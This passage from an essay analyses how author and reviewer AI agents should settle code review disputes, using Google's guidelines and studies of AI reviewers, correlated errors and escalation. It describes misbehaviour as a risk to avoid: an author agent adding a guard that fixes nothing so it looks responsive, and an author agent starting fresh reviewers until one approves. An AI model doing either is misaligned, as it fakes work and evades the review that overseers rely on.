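Deferral is also risky when the author agent is agreeable. Suppose the agent doubts the double-charge comment but avoids the argument by filing a bug that reads "make the retry safe for payments". A week later, another agent picks up the bug without the thread that would have given it reason to doubt the problem, and removes the retry, so the team has still given in to the comment, only later. An author agent should defer only problems it has confirmed, and decline or question the rest.

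### When the reviewer is confused

Sometimes a reviewer reports only that he can't follow the code. Under Google's guidelines, the author should first try to make the code clearer. If she can't, she should add a code comment explaining why the code is there. She should explain herself in the review tool only if the reviewer's comment seems pointless. If one reviewer didn't understand the code, later readers probably won't either. O'Neill's tip sheet suggests small remedies such as a better variable name.

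Among people, this works because the reviewer, a competent programmer new to the code, is a fair sample of future readers. It is less clear whether a reviewer agent is an equally good sample. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) tested small code patterns known to mislead people. It compared how improbable each piece of code was according to a model with recordings of programmers' brain activity. Improbability peaked where the programmers showed signs of confusion, and tended to be higher where those signs were stronger.

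Surprise doesn't always mean misunderstanding, though. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested how well current chatbots predict the output of C++ code with and without such patterns. Several patterns that confuse programmers, including one that relies on operator precedence, made no difference to any model. Numbers written in an unusual base did make a difference, and ChatGPT predicted only two of five outputs correctly with them, compared with all five when the code used ordinary numbers. This is a pilot study with five snippets per pattern, but it suggests that a reviewer agent won't flag some code that confuses people.

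Zhong and colleagues also found that reviewer agents rarely ask questions, so the agents seldom signal confusion. An author agent applying Google's rule would have to guess whether a false alarm came from unclear code or careless reading. When the check was four lines above the line the AI reviewer complained about, the code was probably clear enough already.

If the author agent treats every false alarm as a sign of unclear code, it will make edits that nobody needs. After the double-charge comment, it might add this:

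```
def fetch_rates(is_payment=False):
    if is_payment:
        raise ValueError("Never retry a payment")
```

No code in the shop calls the function with `is_payment` set to true. The code still works, the tests pass and the author looks responsive in the thread, but the next reader will wonder what exchange rates have to do with payments. A reviewer could easily mistake the guard for a real fix. In the experiment on artificial review histories, a simple rule that looked for added conditions and error handling accepted 93% of the partial fixes. No study has measured how often reviewer agents reward a guard that fixes nothing.

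Google's rule is arguably still worth keeping. In a codebase that agents maintain, future readers are mostly agents too, perhaps running on the same model as the reviewer. If that model misreads the function every time, a one-line comment ("Only reads rates, so repeating the request is safe") would save the team from answering the same false alarm every month.

The author agent can test for this with little effort by showing the function to a few fresh agents, without the complaint, and asking what happens if the first request succeeds but its reply is lost. Asking them only to explain the function would be too easy a test, because the chatbots in the C++ study explained nearly all the confusing code correctly, even where they mispredicted its output. If the fresh agents answer correctly, the author agent should leave the code alone and put its explanation in the thread.

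## Which side prevails when the reasons do not settle it

An author can decline a comment with a good reason and still fail to convince the reviewer. Google then asks the reviewer to explain further, showing that he understood the author's reply and adding something new. This sometimes takes a few rounds. Extra rounds are a poor way for agents to find out who is right, since the models Jaiswal and colleagues tested became no better at resisting wrong diagnoses as more of them arrived. A team of agents therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements that doesn't reward persistence.

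### Google's order of authority

Google ranks the considerations that can decide a dispute, starting with technical facts and data, which "overrule opinions and personal preferences".

| What they disagree about | What decides it | An example from the exchange-rate change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | Technical facts and data | Whether three attempts survive a one-second outage |
| Style | The style guide. If it is silent, the existing code. If there is no existing style, the author's choice | `maxAttempts` or `max_attempts` |
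| Design | Engineering principles. If the author shows that several approaches are equally valid, her preference | Whether the retry belongs in this function or in a shared helper |
| Anything else | The reviewer may ask for consistency with the codebase, unless that would make the code worse | Whether to log each failed attempt, as neighbouring functions do |

The author's preference therefore wins in only two situations. In a design dispute, Google expects her to demonstrate, with data or solid engineering principles, that the approaches are equally valid. Saying only "I prefer the loop" is not enough. If she can't demonstrate this, the choice follows the usual principles of software design, which in practice the reviewer applies because he controls the LGTM.

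Google also says that design is almost never just a matter of taste. So the author can't dismiss a design objection as the reviewer's opinion, but the reviewer has to name the principle behind it rather than pass off his own taste as one.

Existing code counts for more in a style dispute, where it overrides the author's preference, than in a design dispute, where the reviewer can appeal to consistency only if no other rule applies. If every other function in the shop's code retries through a shared helper and the author writes her own loop, the reviewer can't win just by pointing to the other functions. But he can argue from design principle that a second retry mechanism gives the team two things to maintain. Many appeals to consistency can be restated this way, so ranking consistency last matters less than it seems to.

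Agents can settle disputes about facts and style fairly easily, because a program can run a test or a formatter. Design disputes are harder, because a model can write a fluent argument in seconds that two designs are equally valid, or that they aren't. An author agent that wants to demonstrate that its design is equally valid should probably have to provide a measurement where one is possible.

### Better, not perfect

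Google's top principle for code review is that reviewers should generally favour approving an imperfect change as long as it "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system. Google reasons that there is no perfect code, only better code, and that developers stop making improvements if reviewers make it too hard to merge anything. A reviewer may still reject a well-designed feature that they don't want in the system, and only an emergency justifies merging a change that definitely makes the codebase worse.

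Under this standard, a dispute can end without anyone deciding who was right. If the author and the reviewer favour different but sound retry designs, either one is better than a function that fails at the first dropped connection, so the reviewer should approve the version the author submitted.

The version with no pause between attempts is a harder case. All three attempts fail within 50 milliseconds, so it can't survive a one-second outage, but it might survive a very short one, which is a small improvement on having no retry. The reviewer can still withhold his LGTM, because it also confirms that the code does what the author claims, and she claims that it handles a one-second outage. If she narrowed the claim in the change description, the standard would favour approval.

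For agents, the approval standard may matter more than the ranking. A reviewer agent that looks for possible improvements will nearly always find another, so a loop that runs until the reviewer is satisfied may never end. Asking only whether the change improves the codebase gives the loop a stopping point. However, a reviewer agent that overrates possible harms, as the models in the vulnerability study did, could still decide that a good change makes the codebase worse.

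### The argument for deferring to the author

In *Software Engineering at Google*, Google's engineers tell reviewers to defer to authors on their approach and to suggest alternatives only when these would make the code easier to understand or work better. Rethinking Software's *Why Code Authors Should Have the Final Say on Code Reviews*, a newsletter essay, goes further. It argues that reviewers should advise and authors should decide, except where safety or legality is at stake. Together with Google's remark that authors are often closer to the code, these sources suggest the following argument:

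1. The author is closer to the code, so she knows relevant things that the reviewer doesn't.
2. She has thought about the problem for longer, perhaps for weeks, while the reviewer has spent an hour on it.
3. She bears the cost of the decision, because she does any extra work and has to live with the result.
4. So when the reasons are evenly balanced, her choice is more likely to be right, and it is fairer to let her make it.

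The claim about cost is doubtful even in human code review. One reader of the essay replied that the final say should go to whoever is woken at night when the code fails and whoever will work on it most. In an open-source project, that is the maintainer rather than an outside contributor who spent weeks on a feature.

Rethinking Software also argues that mistakes do little harm because teams can reverse a change. But teams can also reverse a mistaken concession to the reviewer, so this argument doesn't favour either side.

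Lynch's *How to Make Your Code Reviewer Fall in Love with You* recommends the opposite rule: "Award all ties to your reviewer". If both sides have roughly equal evidence, the code's author should give way, because the reviewer has a better sense of how the code reads the first time. Lynch's example is a reviewer who would rather split an eight-line function into two five-line functions.

Google partly agrees. When reviewers question whether code is understandable, its engineers follow the maxim "the customer is always right", but the author only has to explain the code more clearly, not adopt the reviewer's design. The two rules probably conflict in Lynch's example. If the reviewer is only stating a preference, and neither the style guide nor the existing code settles the matter, Google would leave the function as the author wrote it.

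Lynch's rule is risky for an author agent that gives in easily, because such an agent may see almost any dispute as roughly even. Google's rule has the opposite risk, that a stubborn agent will declare a tie whenever it is losing, though the rule does require the agent to show that there is a tie.

### When both agents run the same model

The argument for deferring to authors assumes that author and reviewer differ in knowledge, effort and what they stand to lose. Two agents may differ much less. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 agent-written pull requests on GitHub that received an AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (4,773 had both kinds of review). An author and reviewer from the same product sometimes share a model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,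 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex author and Codex reviewer are one underlying model with different tasks.

If both agents run the same model, the author is closer to the code mostly because of what it has read. It may have seen the original request, three failed attempts and the test output, while the reviewer has seen only the diff. This context gives the author an advantage, but an agent can pass it on more easily than a human can pass on experience. Once the author has written "this function only reads rates" in the change description and pointed to the relevant lines, the reviewer knows this too and has less reason to defer.

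The CodeRabbit study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, suggests how often the code author's extra knowledge matters. It examined 7,570 comments that developers had apparently rejected as false alarms. In 43.0%, the reviewer agent understood too little about how the whole system was designed or behaved. In 43.4%, it had misread the code under review, and in 10.3% it hadn't seen relevant code in another file. The author's knowledge of the system is most useful in the first group. If the reviewer has misread the code under review, neither side needs to defer, because either can reread it.

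Giving the reviewer more context can help. When Trębacz and colleagues let a GPT-5 reviewer search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff.

The claim that the author has thought for longer is also less convincing for agents. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the session that had produced the work or in a fresh session that saw only the finished piece. Review in a fresh session scored an F1 of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%. So when an author agent rechecks its work and still thinks it is right, that doesn't necessarily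 add much evidence.

Song's results are less reliable than these figures suggest. Song excluded one run because its records might not have been raw model output, and couldn't verify the other runs either. Precision was only 21% to 32% across the four review methods, so most of the reported problems didn't match a planted error, although some of these may have been real faults.

Neither agent bears the consequences of the decision. The author agent's session ends, and the team pays for the extra tokens and deals with any outage. If fairness entitles anyone to the final say, it is the person responsible for the code, who may not have taken part in the thread.

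A same-model reviewer can still be useful. Song's later experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), compared the errors found by different reviews of the same 30 pieces. Two fresh sessions of the same model both caught 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them caught. The overlap between different models was 37% to 46%. Two copies of a model therefore disagree a good deal by chance, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either has special knowledge.

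Using a different model for the second review may catch more errors. One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. This experiment reused the Claude records that Song couldn't verify.

### What happens when the reviewer always wins

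*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which the reviewer's decision is always final. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. One agent wrote a draft program. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and produced the final version, which could be the original draft if it was correct. The agent that wrote the draft could not reply.

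| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Failures fixed | Working programs broken | Passed after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |

Letting the reviewer win helped when Claude reviewed Codex and did harm when Codex reviewed Claude. When the models differ this much, neither the author nor the reviewer should win by default.

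Lee's rule for when a challenge helps gives roughly the same answer. Giving a reviewer the last word improves results only if the share of drafts that already work is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* here is the share of failures the reviewer fixes and *k* is the share of working programs it breaks. When Claude reviewed Codex, 72% of the drafts already worked, which is below the threshold of about 93%. When Codex reviewed Claude, 91% already worked, which is above the threshold of about 71%. The second threshold is very uncertain because only ten of Claude's drafts failed.

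The assumption that authors think for longer than reviewers also failed when Claude reviewed Codex's work. Based on average running times, Claude spent about 74 seconds reviewing a draft that Codex had written in 39. The assumption held when Codex was the reviewer, since it spent about 32 seconds on a draft that had taken Claude 86. In both cases Claude spent longer and was the better judge, but it also solved more problems alone, so the extra time may not be the cause.

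In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang compares the harmful pairing to a junior engineer rewriting a principal engineer's code and concludes, "You always want a more capable model to review your work." This is reasonable advice for a team that has to use the weaker model to write its code. A team that can choose could use Claude alone, which passed 106 problems, since no combination did better.

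It is also harder to tell which model is more capable outside a benchmark. Suzhen Zhong, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada, told LeadDev that an agent good at isolated algorithmic problems may struggle with an organisation's architecture and conventions. Both models in the experiment already have successors, so the ranking may have changed.

The experiment has other limits. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting that had stopped the test system from reading Codex's program, so not every fix corrected faulty reasoning. Xiang and colleagues also compared the two mixed pairings directly and found no statistically significant difference (104 passes against 96).

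The prompt may have caused some of the harm, because it asked the reviewer for a final program without first asking whether the draft needed changing. In one case, Claude's draft used a sorted list to track a median and passed every test. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest telling reviewers to decide first whether to intervene, and to keep the author's structure when in doubt. Their suggestion would be easy to test and is close to Google's advice on deferring to the author's approach.

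### Why a rejected comment may still be right

A team that doesn't know which agent is stronger could look at how often the reviewer has been right. For AI reviewers, the largest set of developer responses comes from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, which examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments and developers' replies to them. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

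Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, but only 43.3% of those rejected, or 24% of all the comments in the study, were false alarms. The researchers classed another 42.0% of the rejected comments as valid but unwanted. In one, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a function, and the developer answered that the team didn't want any while the code was still a prototype. The remaining rejected comments were out of scope (10.0%) or redundant (4.7%), and either kind can still be true.

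Even that figure depends on the developers being right. CodeRabbit warned one developer not to put a Slack user's ID in a field called `state`, for security reasons. The developer replied that the program would need the ID later. The researchers counted this as a false alarm, but the reply did not address whether putting the ID there was safe.

The labelling method probably also inflates the number of rejections. A language model, GPT-5.1, sorted most of the replies and was told to treat each one as a rejection unless the developer agreed, planned to act or called in another person. A reply that only asked CodeRabbit "Are you sure?" would therefore count as a rejection.

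A bigger problem is that the study covers only comments that got a reply. Zhong and colleagues found that when an AI agent started a review conversation, it ended with the agent's first comment 85% to 87% of the time. Developers may have fixed the problems raised in those comments without replying, or ignored them. The acceptance rate also rose by about half a percentage point a month over the study's two years, so the average probably understates the rate for later versions of CodeRabbit.

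OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer are higher. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at the company changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% on pull requests that Codex had written entirely and 53% on human-written ones. This is slight evidence that a model is less useful as a reviewer of its own work, but the two kinds of pull request may differ in other ways. A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, especially if the author is an agent that tends to give in.

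### When to comply, refuse or check

An author agent that can't settle a dispute still has to do something. Let *p* be the probability that the comment is right, *M* the cost of missing a real defect and *C* the cost of a mistaken edit. If the agent refuses without checking, its expected loss is *pM*. If it complies without checking, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Complying is therefore better only when

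*pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If we treat CodeRabbit's acceptance rate as the probability that a comment is right, *p* is 0.364, and complying is better only if *M* is more than about 1.75 times *C*. If we also count valid but unwanted comments as right, *p* rises to about 0.60, and *M* needs to be only about two-thirds of *C*. So when the two mistakes are equally harmful, the better default depends on whether we count those comments as right. The lower figure is probably more useful here, since refusing a suggestion the team doesn't want does little or no harm.

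Suppose the double-charge comment has a 36.4% chance of being right, a missed double charge would cost the shop $1,000, and wrongly deleting the retry would cost $200. Without checking the comment, refusing to delete the retry costs $364 on average, and deleting it costs $127. An agent that minimises expected cost would therefore delete the retry, even though the comment is false. Even an agent that isn't submissive can make this mistake if it accepts a high estimate of the harm, which reviewer agents tend to supply.

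Checking avoids the mistake. If a check costs *K* and always gives the right answer, it beats both defaults when

*K* < min(*pM*, (1 − *p*)*C*)

In this example, any check that costs less than $127 is worthwhile, and searching a short function for a payment call costs an agent only a few cents. Checking is most valuable when complying and refusing look about equally good. It is worth little when the comment is almost certainly right and a mistaken edit would be trivial. If there is a 95% chance that "receive" is misspelt, and a wrong correction would waste a dollar, complying without checking costs five cents on average, so the agent should correct it without checking.

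Real checks make mistakes. Let *m* be the chance that the check clears a real defect and *f* the chance that it confirms a false one. The expected cost of checking is then

*K* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fC*

With the same figures for the exchange-rate change, a check that misses 5% of real defects and confirms 10% of false ones costs about $31 plus *K*, which is still much better than complying. If it misses 30% of real defects, it costs about $122 plus *K* and is worthwhile only if *K* is below about $5. An author agent that only rereads the code could make the same error as a reviewer running on the same model, which would raise *f*. Running the disputed case is usually a better check because the result doesn't depend on either agent's reading.

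Trębacz and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide which comments their reviewer should post in the first place. A comment's value is

P(correct) × *C*<sub>saved</sub> − *C*<sub>human verification</sub> − P(incorrect) × *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>

People's attention is limited, so they chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. The best balance may differ when the author is an agent. If the agent checks every comment with little effort, the reviewer can report more doubtful findings. If it complies without checking, each false alarm may break working code, so the reviewer should post fewer comments than it would for a person.

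## Escalation to a third party

Some disputes remain unresolved after the author and the reviewer have run every check they can. The deciding fact may be in a contract neither of them has seen, or they may agree on the facts and want different things. They then need to escalate the dispute to someone else.

### The human paths

At Google, the author and the reviewer first try to reach consensus by applying the written guidelines. If that becomes difficult, they can meet or hold a video call instead of continuing in comments. If they still disagree, Google lists four common ways to escalate: holding a wider team discussion, having a technical lead weigh in, asking a maintainer of the code for a decision, or asking an engineering manager to help. These are alternatives rather than successive steps, and only the maintainer is described as making a decision. Google insists that nobody should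 let a change sit because the author and reviewer can't agree.

The Tidyverse team keeps the early steps but then usually asks a third team member for "their own review of the review comments". The team reserves wider discussion for particularly complicated issues. Reviewing the comments is a narrower task than reviewing the change again, which could easily produce new complaints. But the team's guide doesn't specify who decides if the third person convinces neither side.

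Chromium's *Respectful Changes*, the project's guide for authors, tells an author at an impasse to step back and not to "attempt to work around a reviewer". She can suggest a meeting or reach out to someone she trusts. One developer interviewed for *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalıklı and Bacchelli, 2022) said that colleagues bypassed him by going to the team leader, who approved their code because it worked. He felt that this "contaminates the code". A team leader is a legitimate person to escalate to, but this was a bypass because nobody weighed the reviewer's objection.

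An author agent could easily get around a reviewer by starting fresh reviewer agents until one approves. If each had a 20% chance of approving a faulty change, and their errors were independent, at least one of five would approve it 67% of the time. A team should therefore require any escalation to include the original objection.

Open-source projects give formal authority to different people. Apache gives it to the objector, since nobody can overrule a justified veto. OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, gives it to each project's core team. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) explains that only core reviewers there can vote +2 to approve a change or −2 to block it, and that a change normally needs two +2 votes. These votes let core reviewers overrule everyone else, but they don't settle a dispute between two core reviewers.

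### Recording the outcome

Google, the Tidyverse team and Chromium all ask people who settle a dispute in conversation to record the outcome on the change. Google says this helps "future readers". Suppose the reviewer objects that retries will use up the shop's monthly quota of exchange-rate requests, then approves the change after the author tells him on a call that the contract has no quota. Without a note, the next code owner to look at the change sees an objection followed by an unexplained approval, and a developer who finds the retry a year later may raise the same objection.

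The note should include the reason. "Discussed offline, keeping the retry" shows that the matter is closed, but a later reader can't tell whether the decision still holds after the shop signs a new contract. Chromium likewise asks authors to keep the decisions and reasoning from conversations before any code is written accessible, for example in a bug report or design document.

Although agents converse in text, a later agent usually can't see their private messages, so the rule should cover any exchange outside the thread.

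### Four things escalation can supply

Escalation combines four functions, and a dispute may need only one of them:

- **New information** is a fact that the author and the reviewer didn't both have.
- **An independent view** comes from someone who is unlikely to repeat either side's mistake.
- **Authority** is the power to make a decision binding on both sides.
- **Finality** means that the dispute ends, and nobody reopens it without new evidence.

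The table shows what each human step usually supplies.

| Step | New information | Independent view | Authority | Finality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author and reviewer talk directly | Often, about things nobody wrote down | No | Only what the reviewer already had | Only if they agree |
| Third team member reviews the comments | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the team grants it | Only if the team grants it |
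| Wider team discussion | Often | Yes, from several people | Depends on the team | Only with a rule for ending it |
| Technical lead | Plans for the system | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Code maintainer | History of the code | Usually | Yes, over that code | Usually |
| Manager | Deadlines and priorities | Rarely on technical points | Yes, over the team's work | Usually |

Which function matters depends on the dispute. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. A manager's ruling that the contract has no quota is worthless if the manager hasn't read the contract. If two retry designs are equally good, almost any ruling that ends the argument will do.

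### How disputes end among people

The best figures come from Hirao and colleagues, who analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and from Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Depending on the project, 15% to 37% of the changes with several scores had received both a positive and a negative score on the same version. The study measures disagreement between reviewers, not between author and reviewer, but projects have to settle both kinds in much the same way.

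When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, projects eventually merged 71% of the changes on average. They merged 43% to 58% of the changes that one core reviewer approved and another then blocked, but 75% to 94% when the block came first. A reviewer who approves after a block has presumably read the objection and found it answered or unconvincing. The figures for blocks that came first are uncertain, though, because no project had more than 52 such changes.

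Merged changes with mixed scores involved one or two more reviewers on average than changes without them, but having more reviewers didn't always lead to a decision. In one Qt dispute, a reviewer approved a change and another blocked it because he wanted its scope expanded. They argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the author abandoned the change, and never submitted another to that project.

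The reasons for the outcomes suggest that reviewers often needed information from outside the code. When core reviewers split over a change and its author later abandoned it, the change was more likely than other abandoned changes to have external problems, mostly release planning or someone else's parallel work on the same problem. In OpenStack's Nova project, reviewers' concerns about changes that split core reviewers were also more often settled without editing the code, for example by merging at a different time. An agent that sees only the diff may have no way to learn about release dates or parallel work.

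Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues interviewed 22 developers, 21 of whom had experienced conflict in code review. When managers stepped in, they sometimes made the final decision, but they also explained earlier decisions, set priorities or changed people's workloads. Teams with no obvious decision-maker gathered evidence from the project's history, voted, or followed an agreed rule, such as choosing the simpler solution or, if two were equally good, the author's preference. The study didn't measure which methods led to better code.

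### Direct conversation between agents

A call helps people because talking is faster than typing and each person may know something they haven't thought to write down. The Chromium project expects a conversation to bring out a series of small "Oh, I didn't know" moments. Two agents that already share all their text have nothing unwritten to learn from each other, so a "call" between them would be another round of comments.

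Often, though, the author agent has seen files that the reviewer agent hasn't, so the agents' equivalent of a call is to hand over those files.

An agent that can supply a failing test should do so before it escalates, because the test may settle the dispute. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), coding agents worked through long series of requests and sometimes submitted faulty work without noticing. When a message told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, they repaired about 30% of the faults in one round and 54% to 59% after eight rounds of the same message. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of the message that didn't name them.

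### Whether a third agent's view is independent

If the author, the reviewer and the deciding agent all run the same model, the deciding agent can correct a random slip but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Using a different model only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same company or are both accurate. By Song's account of the study, when two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice benchmarks, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance.

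Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which each judge accepts false claims, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. They both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With one method of reading judgements from models' internal activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Suppose a reviewer agent and a deciding agent each accept 10% of false claims. If the reviewer makes a false objection, the formula gives a 42% chance that a decider from the same family upholds it, compared with 33% for a decider from another family and 10% for an independent one. Halving the error rate of the same-family decider lowers its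 figure to 29%, so using a more accurate decider can help more than using one from another family.

The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families, and under a second method of reading the activations the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. These were simple true-or-false claims, not code disputes. In a real dispute, the author has also already explained why the claim is false, which should help a decider that weighs the explanation.

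Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts *k* judges, whose errors have an average correlation *φ*, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

On the main dataset *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Human annotators were much more independent of one another, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The models are now old, but there is little reason to assume newer ones are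 more independent.

The choice of deciding agent may largely determine who wins a code review dispute. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten recent models to accept or reject finished implementations, half of them faulty, and the models were right only 53% of the time. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. If these tendencies carry over to disputes, a Claude decider will tend to side with the author and a GPT decider with the reviewer. The test was harder than most rulings would be, though, because the faulty code had already passed its author's own checks and the models had to judge a whole implementation, whereas a decider usually rules on one specific claim.

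A model from another company can also make its own mistakes. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models seemed to come from gaps in those models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool didn't exist. A decider with the same gap as the reviewer could uphold an objection that a library released last month doesn't exist.

When a model acts as the third party, favouritism may be less of a worry than errors it shares with the other models. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models from different companies sorted students' answers into categories, and Claude Fable 5 ruled on the 311 responses that needed adjudication. Its rulings overlapped least with the labels from the other Anthropic model, which suggests that it didn't favour that model but doesn't show that its rulings were right.

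How the third agent takes part also matters. In one comparison, Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic scored five percentage points higher than a system in which three reviewers and a meta-reviewer didn't interact. But interaction can also do harm, as when the critic dropped a valid objection. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which later agents could see earlier agents' conclusions and merely confirmed them. A deciding agent should therefore probably examine the disputed code and write down a provisional answer before it reads either side's argument. It should then read the arguments, because they may contain a fact it missed.

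### An orchestrator's ruling

The orchestrator, the program or agent that assigns the work, can make a final, binding ruling because it controls whether the change moves to the next stage. It may also know what the other agents are working on, which would have helped with the duplicated work in OpenStack and Qt. But it may know less about the disputed code than either side does, especially if it has seen only their summaries.

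An orchestrator that knows no more than the agents can end a dispute over preferences by applying a prearranged rule, such as keeping the author's version when both designs pass the tests. It can also limit the number of rounds. In a factual dispute, ordering a test is safer than ordering an edit. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected correct work with only the message "verification failed", the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. An author agent ordered to "remove the retry" doesn't have the same chance to discover that nothing was wrong.

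Cuadron and Gupta also recommend that a verifier's message go directly to the agent doing the work, instead of stopping at the agent that delegated it. Rulings should also go directly to the working agent, because an orchestrator that shortens "approve if the contract has no quota" to "approve" changes the decision.

### What a human decider needs

A human can supply all four functions. In particular, a person can read the contract, ask the customer or accept a risk on the company's behalf. People also notice different faults from AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real code reviews. People had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the rest. The best agent's top five findings covered 71.9% of all the bugs but missed about a fifth of those people had caught. The study measured bug detection, so it doesn't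 show how well people rule on disputes.

The human's time limits how many disputes agents can escalate. The OpenAI team described earlier merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, or about 14 per working day. If one in ten led to a dispute that took a person 20 minutes to understand, the disputes would take about half an hour a day. At ten times the volume, they would take almost five hours. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models paused agents whose questions queue for the same person. It finds that giving an agent more work it can do without the answer can make it ask sooner, which increases the demand on the human. Keeping agents busy while they wait therefore may not shorten the queue.

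Disagreement between agents is also tiring to judge. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI agents. When the agents disagreed, the teams had to weigh their suggestions, which increased mental load and led to more caution and more mistakes. A long thread of fluent arguments would probably affect an engineer the same way.

Medicine offers a better format. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), pairs of annotators answered questions about patients with a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The haematologist saw both answers side by side, with each annotator's evidence and comments, could open the same patient record, and could adopt either answer or give a different one.

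A dispute record for code could follow the same pattern. Suppose the two agents disagree about the quota, and neither can see the contract:

```
Decide: May fetch_rates make up to three requests per refresh?
Where: rates.py, lines 41-47. The merge is waiting.

Reviewer: No. Retries could use up our monthly quota.
Author: Yes. It retries only after a failed request.

Both sides accept that a successful refresh still makes one request. In a simulated outage, it made three. We don't know our monthly quota or current use, and the places to look are the provider's contract and usage page.

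If wrongly approved: We may pay extra or lose access.
If wrongly refused: Rates fail in every short outage.
Options: three attempts / two attempts / something else
```

A person who knows the contract could answer this in under a minute, and anyone else can see exactly what to look up. The "Both accept" line means they don't have to reread settled arguments, and the two "wrongly" lines let them decide how carefully to answer. The last option matters because both agents may be wrong, or the provider may sell a larger quota for a few dollars.

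Each agent should write its own position, because an author agent that summarises the reviewer's objection can easily weaken it. Before the record reaches a person, a program can check that the cited lines exist and rerun any test. The record should leave out the reviewer's severity label, or at least show the evidence for it. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other companies rated 55% of their false alarms "Major" or "Critical".

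The person who makes the ruling should post it on the change, with the evidence that decided it and the reason the other side's objection failed. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that a majority vote or an AI judge can produce an answer without either. The person should also say whether the ruling covers only this change or every retry in the shop's code. Otherwise, the next pair of agents may raise the same question again, or apply the ruling to payments when it wasn't meant to cover them.

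## Courtesy, rank and conflict between people

After a ruling on the code, the author and the reviewer may have to work together again the next day, and much of the guidance on human code review is meant to keep that possible. Google tells reviewers to comment on the code and never on the developer. If a reviewer is harsh anyway, Google wants the author to work out what constructive point he is trying to make and answer as if he had said only that. She should never reply in anger, because the reply "will live forever in the code review tool". If he stays rude, she should tell him so in person or by private email, and go to her manager only if that doesn't work.

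Google also reassures reviewers who are afraid of upsetting an author. Developers sometimes get upset when a reviewer insists on an improvement, but usually only briefly, and they are often grateful later. This reassurance stops considerate reviewers from dropping valid objections.

### How often reviews go badly

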